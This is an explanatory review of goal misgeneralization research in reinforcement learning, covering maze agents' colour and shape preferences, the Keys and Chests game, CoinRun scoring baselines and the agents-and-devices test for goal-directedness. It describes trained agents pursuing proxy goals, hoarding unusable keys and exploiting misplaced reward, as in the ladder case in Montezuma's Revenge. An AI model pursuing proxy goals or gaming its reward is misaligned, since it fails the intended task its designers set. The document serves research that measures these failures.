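An agent that had only ever pursued one or two objects might choose among the others haphazardly. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

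P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means the agent should pick A about 76% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. Most agents therefore had a fairly consistent ranking of objects, although training did not require one.

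Brown and Young then averaged the scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. On average, shape mattered more than colour, though not for every agent. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

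### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young found that, after the second stage of training, the two-stage agents still valued features that had appeared only in the first goal. For example, one agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It already went for red things, so it had less to learn in the second stage.

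Brown and Young capture these effects in a model they call latent policy gradients. Every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target T. Leaving out the model's starting values and the influence of features on one another, each feature of the trained object changes by

change = (T − object's current value) × s / (s_colour + s_shape)

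where s is the feature's own strength, meaning how readily training affects it. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. With T = 1 and all values starting at 0, the red diamond and the red cross work out like this:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

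After the first stage, a red cross is worth 0.56 because it is red. The second stage adds only 0.44, and about a third of that goes to red. Diamond keeps its value because the second stage does not involve it. The simplified formula thus reproduces the lasting old goal, the stronger shared feature and the weak new one. It also shows that the red-diamond agent favoured colour because red is stronger than diamond, but weaker than cross.

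The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version given only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. A version given both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, almost the same as the full model. The order of the goals had clear effects when they shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation.

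Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having many similar combinations of goals partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, an individual agent, such as the red-diamond agent, could have behaved differently with another seed.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The three sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

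| | Original Variant 2 | Simplified maze (2023) | 8×8 maze (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a cell | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Colour of the training goal | Yellow | Yellow, red or white | Black, red or blue |
| Shape of the training goal | Line (gem in the preprint) | Line | Cross, diamond, plus or ring |
| Network | IMPALA-style | IMPALA-style | Shallower convolutional network |
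| Seeds per set-up | Ten | 100 or more | One |
| Main finding | Colour over shape | Depends largely on the colour channel | Shape over colour on average |

No one has varied these features one at a time, so any explanation of the different findings is an inference.

Low resolution could help explain the original result, since an object made of 1 to 4 pixels has a colour but hardly any shape. It can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also chose the gem over the red line in the simplified maze, where the cells were almost as large as Brown and Young's.

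The choice of colours probably matters more. The yellow gem appears in the red and green channels, as the yellow training line does. The red line appears only in the red channel, so an agent that relies on the green channel can't choose it by sight. The colours in Brown and Young's mazes may have had the opposite effect. Their floor had to be lighter than black, or the black walls and objects would not have shown up. On a white floor, red and blue objects would both look dark in the green channel, so an agent that used that channel would recognize the trained shape in either colour.

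The particular shapes also matter. If Brown and Young had trained only on red diamonds, they might have concluded that colour outweighs shape. The original experiments used only two training shapes, first a gem and then a line, one at a time. Two shapes are too few to support a general claim about shape.

Brown and Young link their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify images by shape. Since all three teams used convolutional networks, that tendency alone can't explain why their findings differ, though differences in network design might contribute. Adding yellow objects to the 8×8 mazes, and running them once with a black floor and once with a white one, would show how much of the difference comes from the colour channels.

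## Keys and Chests: collecting more keys than there are chests

In the CoinRun and Maze experiments, an agent could pursue the wrong place or feature and still earn full reward in training. Keys and Chests is different because collecting keys earns no reward by itself. It is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only because keys open chests. The experiment tests whether an agent keeps collecting keys when it already has more than it can use.

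### The rules and the change in numbers

Koch and colleagues replaced the coloured keys and locks of Heist with identical keys and chests, and the rules are simple:

- When the agent reaches a key, the key goes into its inventory, which the game shows in the top right corner of the screen.
- When the agent reaches a chest with at least one key in its inventory, the chest opens and uses up one key.
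- The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens.

Training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes have twice as many keys as chests. With K keys and C chests within reach, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. A made-up pair of levels shows what this means for the value of a key:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3 | 6 |
| Chests | 6 | 3 |
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
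| Keys left over | 0 | 3 |
| Cost of skipping one key | One chest | Nothing |

In training, the agent should take every key, because each one it leaves behind means one fewer chest it can open. It doesn't have to search hard for chests, since it will often pass one on the way to the next key. In the test, three keys are enough and chests are scarce, so fetching a fourth key wastes time.

An agent that collected keys but avoided chests would have received no reward in training, so the training levels did provide evidence that chests matter. But they never contained more keys than chests, so the agent had little reason to learn when to stop collecting keys.

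PPO can reinforce picking up a key even though the game gives no reward for it, because the critic predicts a higher return once the agent holds one. This prediction is accurate in training, where the agent uses almost every key to open a chest.

In the published version of the paper, Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys are less sparse than the reward but still correlate with it. A skilled agent can't collect keys much more often than it earns rewards, though, because in training it opens about one chest for every key it takes. The difference may matter more early in training, when an agent that has found a key can still fail to reach a chest.

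### What the agent did

In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory display, which it could not pick up, while chests stayed closed. Koch and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

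The change in the numbers of keys and chests may explain why the agent chased the display. In training, a skilled agent soon uses up its keys, so the display is often empty. In the test, the spare keys stay in the display however many chests the agent opens, which the agent rarely saw in training.

This part of the agent's behaviour has features of both types of failure. Heading for keys suggests a wrong goal, but getting stuck in front of keys it cannot reach is a failure of capability.

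### How much the detours cost

Koch and colleagues tracked the agent's average return during training and found that it was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from collecting keys, because they give the ratios of keys to chests but not the numbers, which determine how many chests an agent can open. If the test levels had fewer chests than the training levels had keys, even a perfect agent would score lower on the test levels.

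Delay alone is unlikely to explain a large gap, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and γ is 0.999, the discount factor used in training. An agent that opens two chests at steps 20 and 40 gets a return of

0.999²⁰ + 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.980 + 0.961 = 1.941

If it makes a detour for spare keys after the first chest and opens the second at step 100, it gets

0.999²⁰ + 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.980 + 0.905 = 1.885

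The detour lowers the return by about 3%, entirely because of discounting. An agent that never opens the second chest gets a return of 0.980, about half of the best return. A much lower test return must therefore come mainly from chests that the agent left closed, or from levels with fewer chests.

Discounting also only weakly discourages detours. With γ = 0.99, the same detour would reduce the discounted return by about 20%. But even with a stronger penalty, the agent would learn to leave spare keys alone only if it encountered some in training.

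### A goal, an order or a habit

The agent may value keys in themselves, in which case a means has become a final goal. This reading is closest to Koch and colleagues' description. But opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that valued holding keys would have a reason to avoid chests, and this agent opened some of them. If it valued anything about keys, it probably valued picking them up.

In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi suggested a different description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent goes on to open all the chests when it isn't stuck on its inventory. If it does, it still does what the designers rewarded, only later than it could have. That would be inefficient, with a loss closer to the 3% in the example, but hardly a wrong goal.

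The agent may also have no preference for keys and simply repeat what worked in training. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, provides evidence that such habits can persist. The agent was trained with PPO on the original Heist game, where it had to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) before it could reach the gem. In one test, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

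An agent that valued blue keys for their own sake would do the same, so this result alone doesn't show whether the agent has a habit or a goal. A second result in the thesis is some evidence that it learned a sequence. When the researcher added a constant to all the activations in one layer of the network, the agent went for the green key first in up to 94% of trials and could still find its way. The researcher suggests that the change imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone, but cautions that the intervention may not work through the process the network normally uses to choose a target.

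### Observations that would separate them

When Barnett proposed the game, he suggested writing two programs by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens as many chests as possible, and checking which of them the trained agent resembles more. Koch and colleagues describe their agent's behaviour but do not report this comparison.

The comparison would show whether the agent collects too many keys. Testing adamShimi's suggestion would require a third program, because an agent that takes all the keys before opening any chests behaves like a pure key collector until it picks up the last key. After that, the pure key collector has no reason to go anywhere, while the other agent opens every chest it can. The episode would have to be long enough for both stages, and the inventory display hidden from the agent so that it couldn't get stuck there.

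An agent carrying a key opens any chest it runs into, so some chests will open by accident. Running the hand-written key collector would show how many. If the trained agent opens many more than that, it is seeking out chests as well as keys.

A habit is harder to tell apart from a preference for keys, since both lead the agent to take spare keys in ordinary test levels. Unfamiliar levels would help distinguish them. For example, the agent could start with enough keys for every chest, with a chest right beside it and the only other key at the end of a longer detour than any it made in training. An agent that pursues keys should still make the detour, whereas one following a habit tied to familiar situations is less likely to.

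The difference matters more for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere than for describing the original test. A habit that reliably leads to keys in many kinds of levels would also count as a behavioural objective.

### A version with fixed numbers

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilds the game with known numbers of objects. A mouse moves through a 13×13 grid where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Opening a chest gives a reward of 1, and the mouse can open at most three in either case. The episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the numbers of keys and chests allow, or after 128 steps.

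Swapping the numbers of keys and chests makes returns easier to compare between the two settings than in the original game. Walls can cut off some of the objects, so the mouse can't always open three chests. But the generator places keys and chests in the same way, so walls reduce the number of chests the mouse can open equally, on average, in both settings.

Instead of a colour picture, the mouse gets five grids of yes-or-no values, for the walls, the mouse, the chests, the keys in the maze and the keys in its inventory. Because held keys have their own grid, the mouse has less reason to confuse them with keys it could still collect. It also sees the whole maze and could learn a rule that works in both settings, such as going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. Yet agents trained almost entirely on levels with 3 keys did well on those and poorly on levels with 10. Regret-based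 training, which concentrates on levels where the agent falls short of the best possible return, had mixed results in this game.

The proxy goal in the maze game, reaching the corner, is easy to define as a reward of 1 for getting there. Collecting too many keys is harder to define, because an agent whose only goal is to open chests also needs keys. It may even benefit from picking up several at once, if a short delay in reaching the next chest saves more time on later ones. How many keys are too many depends on the layout. For example, when all 10 keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, collecting them all takes no extra time.

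The researchers therefore describe the proxy as a weighted reward:

1 − η for each key, η for each chest

where η lies between 0 and 1. They never train an agent on this reward. Suppose η is 0.2, so a key is worth 0.8 and a chest 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the two strategies compare as follows in a level where the mouse can reach everything in time:

| Strategy with 10 keys and 3 chests | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
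|---|---|---|
| Take 3 keys, open 3 chests | 3 | 3.0 |
| Take 10 keys, open 3 chests | 3 | 8.6 |

The third chest ends the episode, so a mouse that maximizes the proxy has to collect the spare keys before opening it. With η = 0.9, the proxy rewards would be 3.0 and 3.7, a much weaker incentive to collect spare keys. The game itself doesn't determine which value of η best describes a trained agent.

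Counting the keys the agent holds avoids this choice. This count is the number of keys collected minus the number of chests opened. It never exceeds one if the mouse uses each key before taking another, and it reaches ten if the mouse takes all ten keys before visiting a chest. In a level with 3 chests, a high count shows that the mouse has collected more keys than it can use, but not why, since an agent that values keys and one that merely collects them first can hold the same number. The count also needs to be read alongside the return, because a mouse may pick up spare keys that are on its way.

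### When the reward itself confuses means and ends

In Keys and Chests, the designers rewarded only the final goal, but training led the agent to pursue keys excessively. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that themselves give credit for an instrumental goal. It shows that even a little misplaced credit can lead to the worst possible behaviour when the agent can't return to the final goal often and can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

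Suppose an agent waits about 100 steps, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of -1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100 and starts again. Its average reward is about 0.97 per step. If a flawed reward function assigns 5 to the intermediate state, the agent maximizes that function by staying there, where its true reward is -1 per step. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent trained on a learned reward function that gave credit for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely.

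These are cases of reward misspecification, in which the agents can keep collecting misplaced reward indefinitely. But the Keys and Chests agent can pick up each key only once, which limits its detours. The keys in the inventory display are an exception because they never disappear, so the agent can keep trying to reach them until the episode ends.

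## Counting failures and choosing a baseline

A few videos are enough to show that an agent can run past a coin or chase keys it cannot use. Researchers have to count episodes to measure how often this happens. They also need a baseline to interpret the count, because in CoinRun, for example, an agent that only runs right will still bump into the coin in many episodes.

### Two kinds of failed episode

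jbkjr and Langosco counted two outcomes in CoinRun:

- **Capability failure:** the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counted failures in CoinRun for a series of agents that differed in how many of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. The first agent in the series was trained with the coin at the end of every level.

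In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with an agent whose visual input they corrupted by changing the contrast. Moving the coin leaves the rest of the image intact, so there is less reason to expect the agent to lose its skill.

Some episodes are hard to classify. An agent that stalls in front of an enemy and one that jumps against the end wall both run out of time, so the two cases can be distinguished only by the agent's position.

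An agent may also run past the coin and then fall into a chasm before the end. This is a capability failure under the definitions above, even though the agent had already ignored the coin. The count of goal misgeneralization therefore misses some episodes in which the agent pursued the wrong goal. A wrong goal can also lead to more deaths, because an agent heading for the end has to pass more obstacles than one that stops at the coin.

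### Two rates from different levels

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failure on the kind of levels used in training, most of which had the coin by the right-hand wall. They measured goal misgeneralization on test levels with randomly placed coins. The 2021 post does not make this distinction, so a reader would assume that both rates came from the test levels.

The rates come from different levels, so adding them makes no sense, and subtracting them from 100% doesn't give how often the agent got the coin.

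A low rate of capability failure shows that the agent learned to play levels like those in training. Test episodes counted as goal misgeneralization are also evidence of skill, because the agent reached the end of the level in each one. But neither rate measures how often the agent died or got stuck in the test. For example, two agents would have identical published rates if both failed on 3% of training levels and ran past the coin in 30% of test levels. Yet the first might get the coin in the remaining 70% of test levels, while the second gets it in 20% and dies in 50%.

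For the agent trained with fixed coins, this is probably a small problem, because the test levels have the same kinds of obstacles as the training levels. It matters more for the rest of the series. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi asked why capability failures became more frequent as more training levels had randomly placed coins. adamShimi guessed that an agent learns from a few such levels that it should do something more complicated than go right, before it is competent enough to do it.

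Another possibility is that agents looking for coins hesitate or turn back, and so run out of time more often. Either way, a lower rate of goal misgeneralization is an improvement only if the agents collect more coins, because the rate also falls when more agents die before reaching the end. A full count would show how often agents got the coin, how often they reached the end without it, and how often they died or got stuck, all on the same test levels.

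### Why a coin rate means little alone

Suppose an agent gets the coin in 60% of test levels. Write b for the share of coins that an equally skilled agent would hit while ignoring them, and c for the share it would collect if it always went for the coin. If the agent goes for the coin in a share q of the levels and otherwise just runs right, then

coin rate = qc + (1 − q)b

so

q = (coin rate − b) / (c − b)

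Suppose c is 95%, which allows for some deaths. If b is 20%, meaning that 20% of coins lie where a running agent hits them, q is about 53%, so the agent goes for the coin in roughly half of the levels. If b is 55%, q is about 13%. If b is 60%, q is 0 and the agent never goes for the coin.

The same coin rate can therefore describe an agent that often pursues coins or one that never does, depending on b. The two CoinRun studies that estimated b used different methods.

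### A coin the agent cannot see

Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, which they describe as the base rate for a "fully misgeneralizing" policy. Such a policy can still run and jump, but the coin can't influence where it goes.

The agent trained with fixed coins had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than this baseline, meaning that it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it. According to the paper, the agent trained with fixed coins generally ignores the coin completely, so one would expect the two rates to match.

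Taken at face value, this means that seeing a coin had some effect on the agent. In training, the agent saw a coin at the end of every successful run, so it may have learned a small response to coins, such as jumping when one is close. An agent with this response could still mostly just run right, but "ignores the coin completely" would be a slight exaggeration.

Deaths could also produce the gap. An agent might touch an invisible coin in 50% of levels, reach the end without it in 40% and die before doing either in 10%. If the baseline counts every level without the coin as a miss, it would be 50%. But the agent's rate of goal misgeneralization would be only 40%, because goal misgeneralization requires reaching the end. The agent would fall below the baseline even though it never reacted to a coin. Langosco and colleagues describe the baseline only in terms of how often the agent would touch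 the coin, and they do not say how they treated deaths.

A cleaner test would run the same agent twice on the same levels, once with the coin drawn and once without, and count all three outcomes each time. Any consistent difference would come from seeing the coin.

### A script that runs right

Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a simple script that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The script got the coin in 55.50%.

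The trained agent leads the script by 3.63 percentage points. Each was run on 50,000 levels, so chance differences between levels would typically account for no more than about 0.6 points. This agent therefore does collect more coins than the script, though agents trained with other seeds might have a larger or smaller lead.

Armstrong and colleagues think the lead may come only from skill, because the trained agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. An invented example shows how little extra skill this would take. Split the coin rate into the chance of surviving as far as the coin and the chance of touching it when passing:

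| | Gets as far as the coin | Touches it when passing | Coin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 74% | 75% | 55.5% |
| Slightly more skilled agent | 79% | 75% | 59% |
| Much more skilled agent | 95% | 62% | 59% |

The slightly more skilled agent has the full lead without being drawn to coins at all. The much more skilled agent has the same lead even though it touches a smaller share of the coins it passes. This could happen in the real game because the script jumps at random and may hit coins that a trained agent would run underneath.

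The script's rate could be higher or lower than that of a skilled agent that ignores coins. The small lead is consistent with the agent ignoring coins, but doesn't prove it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also watched their agent play, and saw it continue past the coin.

They note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper. An author of that paper confirmed to them that the earlier team had used a different baseline, and considered their scoring method reasonable. The two baselines differ as follows:

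| | Invisible coin | Right-moving script |
|---|---|---|
| What it cannot see | The coin | Anything |
| Skill at avoiding obstacles | Meant to be that of a capable agent | None |
| When it jumps | When the policy chooses to | At random |
| What a higher coin rate than this can show | That seeing the coin affects the agent | Better survival, attraction to coins, or both |

The invisible coin is the better baseline for testing whether an agent responds to coins, provided that the agents are equally skilled and the researchers count deaths the same way. The script is easier to reproduce because it requires no network training. It also shows that a coin rate above 50% requires no learning.

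### Who made the comparison

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who wrote the 2023 paper with three others, co-founded Aligned AI, and the paper promotes the company's proprietary method for getting agents to pursue the coin. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that a patent on the method was pending and that the company had recently raised $730,000 at a $24 million valuation. The company therefore had a financial interest in a test on which ordinary agents do badly.

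This is only a weak reason to doubt the figure for the standard agent, since two other teams also found that such agents run past the coin, but it is a reason to check how the baseline affects the paper's main claim. Armstrong and colleagues express the benefit of their method as a multiple of the standard agent's lead over the script. If the baseline were two points higher, that lead would shrink from 3.63 to 1.63 points and the multiple would nearly double, even though no agent's coin rate had changed. The raw coin rates are a safer basis for comparing agents.

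Kahn's article misdescribes its baseline script as "an agent just performing random actions", when every one of the script's actions moves it right. An agent that chose at random among all the game's actions would also move left and stand still, and would probably collect far fewer coins. The standard agent's small lead is therefore over a script that already moves in the correct direction most of the time.

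### Accidental contact and skill in mazes

An agent can also touch the wrong object by accident in a maze. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

The same arithmetic as in CoinRun turns such a percentage into an estimate of how often an agent goes for each object. If it heads for the gem in a share q of the levels and for the line in the rest, it will reach the gem first in

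0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

of them. An agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of levels is therefore heading for it in about 75%. The limits of 20% and 80% are approximate, because they come from testing one agent, and another agent may take different routes through the maze.

A result near 50% is harder to interpret. It could come from an agent that navigates well and has no preference, or from one that wanders and touches whichever object it meets. Counting successes would not distinguish these agents, because even an agent acting at random usually reaches one of the objects within the 500-step time limit.

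Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length instead, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They plotted each agent's preference against its average episode length to show whether agents with unusual preferences had kept their skill.

The average number of steps can mislead when an agent is skilled in some levels and stuck in others. An agent that needs 4 steps in 60% of levels and times out in the other 40% averages about 202 steps, which looks worse than random play, although its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention this problem but say they rarely saw it in practice. Reporting the share of levels in which the agent timed out would reveal it.

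### Scoring agents on the proxy goal

Episode length measures how well the agent reaches either object. Scoring the trained agent on the proxy goal itself is a more direct check, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this for three games.

Two of the games are the versions of Maze and of Keys and Chests described earlier. In the third, cheese lies on a dish in nearly all training levels, and in the test the cheese and the dish are usually in different places. The intended reward is for reaching the cheese. The proxy scores are:

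- **Cheese in the corner:** 1 for reaching the corner for the first time.
- **Cheese on a dish:** 1 for reaching the dish.
- **Keys and Chests:** the average number of keys the mouse is holding.

Agents from every training set-up were tested on 256 ordinary levels and 256 distinguishing ones. In the two cheese games, all agents did well on the ordinary levels. So did the agents in Keys and Chests, except those trained only on levels with many keys, which had never trained on an ordinary level.

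On the distinguishing levels, set-ups with low intended reward tended to have high proxy scores. An agent that had lost its skill would have scored badly on both. The low intended reward therefore came mainly from agents that still navigated well but went to the wrong place or collected more keys than they could use.

Unlike the CoinRun count, this check measures skill on the test levels. How to read the proxy score depends on what ends an episode. In the dish game, reaching either object ends it, so when the two objects are apart, a mouse can earn the intended reward or the proxy reward but not both. In the corner game, only the cheese ends the episode, so a mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese earns both rewards. A high proxy score alone would therefore not show that the mouse ignored the cheese.

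In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so an agent that has only learned to go right can fail to reach the end of the level because it hits the coin on the way. If this happens in 55% of levels, its proxy score cannot exceed 45%, however skilled it is. A fair proxy score would require letting the agent continue after it touches the coin.

Mazes with random walls also need an upper baseline, because in some of them no agent can reach the cheese. The paper therefore uses agents trained only on distinguishing levels to indicate the highest return to expect. Without this baseline, a reader could mistake impossible levels for agent failures.

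### Four invented agents

The following table shows these measures for four invented CoinRun agents. Each agent dies or gets stuck in only 3% of training-type levels. The test levels have randomly placed coins and some unfamiliar artwork, which two of the agents handle poorly. The right-moving script gets 55% of the coins.

| | Competent | Wrong goal | Lost skill | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test:** got the coin | 95% | 59% | 30% | 65% |
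| **Test:** reached the end without it | 2% | 36% | 5% | 15% |
| **Test:** died or got stuck | 3% | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| **Same levels, coin invisible:** touched it | 58% | 59% | 30% | 45% |
| Lead over the script, in points | +40 | +4 | −25 | +10 |
| Lead over its own invisible-coin rate, in points | +37 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Share of misses in which it reached the end | 2 of 5 | 36 of 41 | 5 of 70 | 15 of 35 |

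The two rates in the 2022 paper make the agent that lost its skill look almost as good as the competent one. Both fail on 3% of levels like those used in training. The agent that lost its skill runs past the coin to the end in 5% of test levels, and the competent agent does so in 2%. The agents differ in how often they die on the test levels.

The agent with the wrong goal gets most of the coins and beats the script by 4 points, about as much as the real agent did in 2023. But it touches as many coins when it cannot see them, so its lead comes entirely from skill. When it misses a coin, it nearly always reaches the end of the level, as expected of a capable agent that just runs to the right.

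The mixed agent responds to coins, since seeing them raises its collection rate by 20 points. Comparing the agent with the script shows only half of this effect, because the agent often dies or gets stuck, so it would collect fewer coins than the script if it ignored them. The agent also runs past some coins to the end, and we can't tell from these averages when it does so. It might collect coins close to its path and skip those that need a detour, or it might pursue coins only in levels with familiar artwork. Sorting the test levels by coin position and artwork would help distinguish these explanations.

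## Testing whether behaviour is goal-directed: agents and devices

Counting outcomes works in CoinRun because the researchers already suspected which wrong goal the agent had learned. When nobody has guessed the goal, an agent that pursues it skilfully can seem to be wandering. The published version of the CoinRun paper therefore gives a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that doesn't specify the wrong goal in advance. The definition builds on a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018) for estimating, from behaviour alone, whether a system pursues a goal.

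### Two ways to predict a path

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between predicting what a thing will do from its mechanism and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues take three examples from him. Physics predicts the curve of a falling stone, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the room near the set temperature". The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as a mechanism takes a long list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

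In their terms, a device is a rule that leads directly from observations to actions, and an agent is a goal together with actions that serve it. The same trained network can fit both descriptions, so the method asks which of them better predicts the path it took. Write τ for the path. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ w(R) p(τ | R), summed over goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ w(d) p(τ | d), summed over devices d

R is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and its prior weight w(R) is how plausible the goal seemed before anyone saw the path. The term p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R, with occasional mistakes, would take this path. The symbols for devices work in the same way. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so a longer list of goals or devices is no advantage in itself. Langosco and colleagues describe the two sums, called mixtures, as the probabilities of the path if the policy is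 goal-directed and if it is not.

If both descriptions were equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

In the published paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if

- its reward in the test environment is low, and
- p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) for the paths it takes there.

A policy that gets the intended object earns high reward, so it doesn't count. One that wanders earns low reward, but no goal predicts its path well. The same quantities also show which goals fit the path best:

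p(R | τ) = w(R) p(τ | R) / p_agt(τ)

This is the posterior over goals, and the goal with the highest value is the best candidate for the policy's behavioural objective.

### A ten-step path worked by hand

Suppose a policy takes ten steps through a winding corridor to a certain square, and only one of the four possible moves is correct at each step. An agent pursuing that square picks a move at random with probability e, its error rate, and otherwise makes the correct move. A random move is correct a quarter of the time, so the agent's chance of a correct move is 1 − 3e/4, and its chance of ten in a row is (1 − 3e/4)¹⁰. This probability is 1 for e = 0, about 0.46 for e = 0.1 and about 0.009 for e = 0.5.

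Since the error rate is unknown, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ (1 − 3e/4)¹⁰ de = (4/33)(1 − (1/4)¹¹) ≈ 0.12

Random movement would produce the same path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Orseau and colleagues use a slightly different definition, in which an error is always a wrong move. This gives the path a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09.

However, the goal was not known beforehand. In a grid of 400 equally weighted squares, this square has a prior of 1/400, so it contributes about 0.12/400 = 0.0003 to p_agt, which is still about 300 times the probability under random movement. Six correct moves in a row are enough to offset the prior when the alternative is random movement.

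The evidence is weaker in an open grid. If the goal is up and to the right, "up" and "right" are both correct moves, so a perfect agent could choose either. With two correct moves at every step, the average falls to about 0.00018, and the prior reduces it to about 0.0000004, less than half the probability under random movement. Squares farther up and to the right would also fit the path and raise the total, but the observer would be less sure which square was the goal.

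### Four kinds of path in a 20 by 20 grid

Koch and colleagues checked the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four moves. Laurent Orseau ran the calculation to a specification by Langosco and Krueger. They fixed a start square s and a goal square g, and then generated four kinds of path, drawing a new random start for every path:

| Kind of path | Where the true goal is | How the path runs |
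|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | At g | Shortest path to g |
| Goal misgeneralization | At a random square | Shortest path to g, where the goal used to be |
| Capability failure | At g | Random moves for 50 steps, but if the path meets the shortest route from s to g, it follows that route to g |
| Robust | At a random square | Shortest path to the true goal |

The capability failure simulates a policy that has memorized one route and cannot navigate anywhere else. The misgeneralization paths simulate the Maze agents that headed for the corner.

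For the agent mixture, the possible goals were every accessible square and the marked goal, wherever it was, all with equal weight. A device's only input was the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), in the direction of its last move. The prior was uniform over rules for choosing a move from that input. Both calculations averaged over error rates from 0 to 1, as in the ten-step example.

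The results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a smaller number means a better prediction:

| Kind of path | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | P(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The logarithms appear to be natural, because 50 random choices among four moves give 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3, close to the device figure for the capability failure. If so, the difference of 15.9 between the two columns means that the misgeneralizing path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

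For the capability failure, the posterior is

e⁻⁷² / (e⁻⁷² + e⁻⁶⁹) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

The printed value is 0.0674. Rounding could explain the gap, since the unrounded values of 72 and 69 may differ by anywhere between 2 and 4, which would put the posterior between 0.018 and 0.119. Averaging could also explain it, since two paths with differences of 2 and 4 have an average difference of 3 but an average posterior of 0.069.

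The numbers should be compared across a row, not down a column. In-distribution and misgeneralizing paths both take the shortest way to g, so they are equally goal-directed, and the larger figures for misgeneralization probably come from longer paths. The reward separates these two cases, so the comparison of agents and devices is needed only to separate misgeneralization from capability failure.

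For the random path, the odds against an agent are only about 14 to 1 on the printed posterior, whereas the odds in favour of an agent elsewhere are millions to one. A random path follows neither a goal nor a simple rule. For a random walk of 100 steps, Orseau and colleagues found scores of 141.64 for the device mixture and 144.11 for the agent mixture, where lower is better. Guessing every move with equal probability would have scored 138.6. Both mixtures did worse than guessing, so a low P(agent | τ) can mean that neither description fits.

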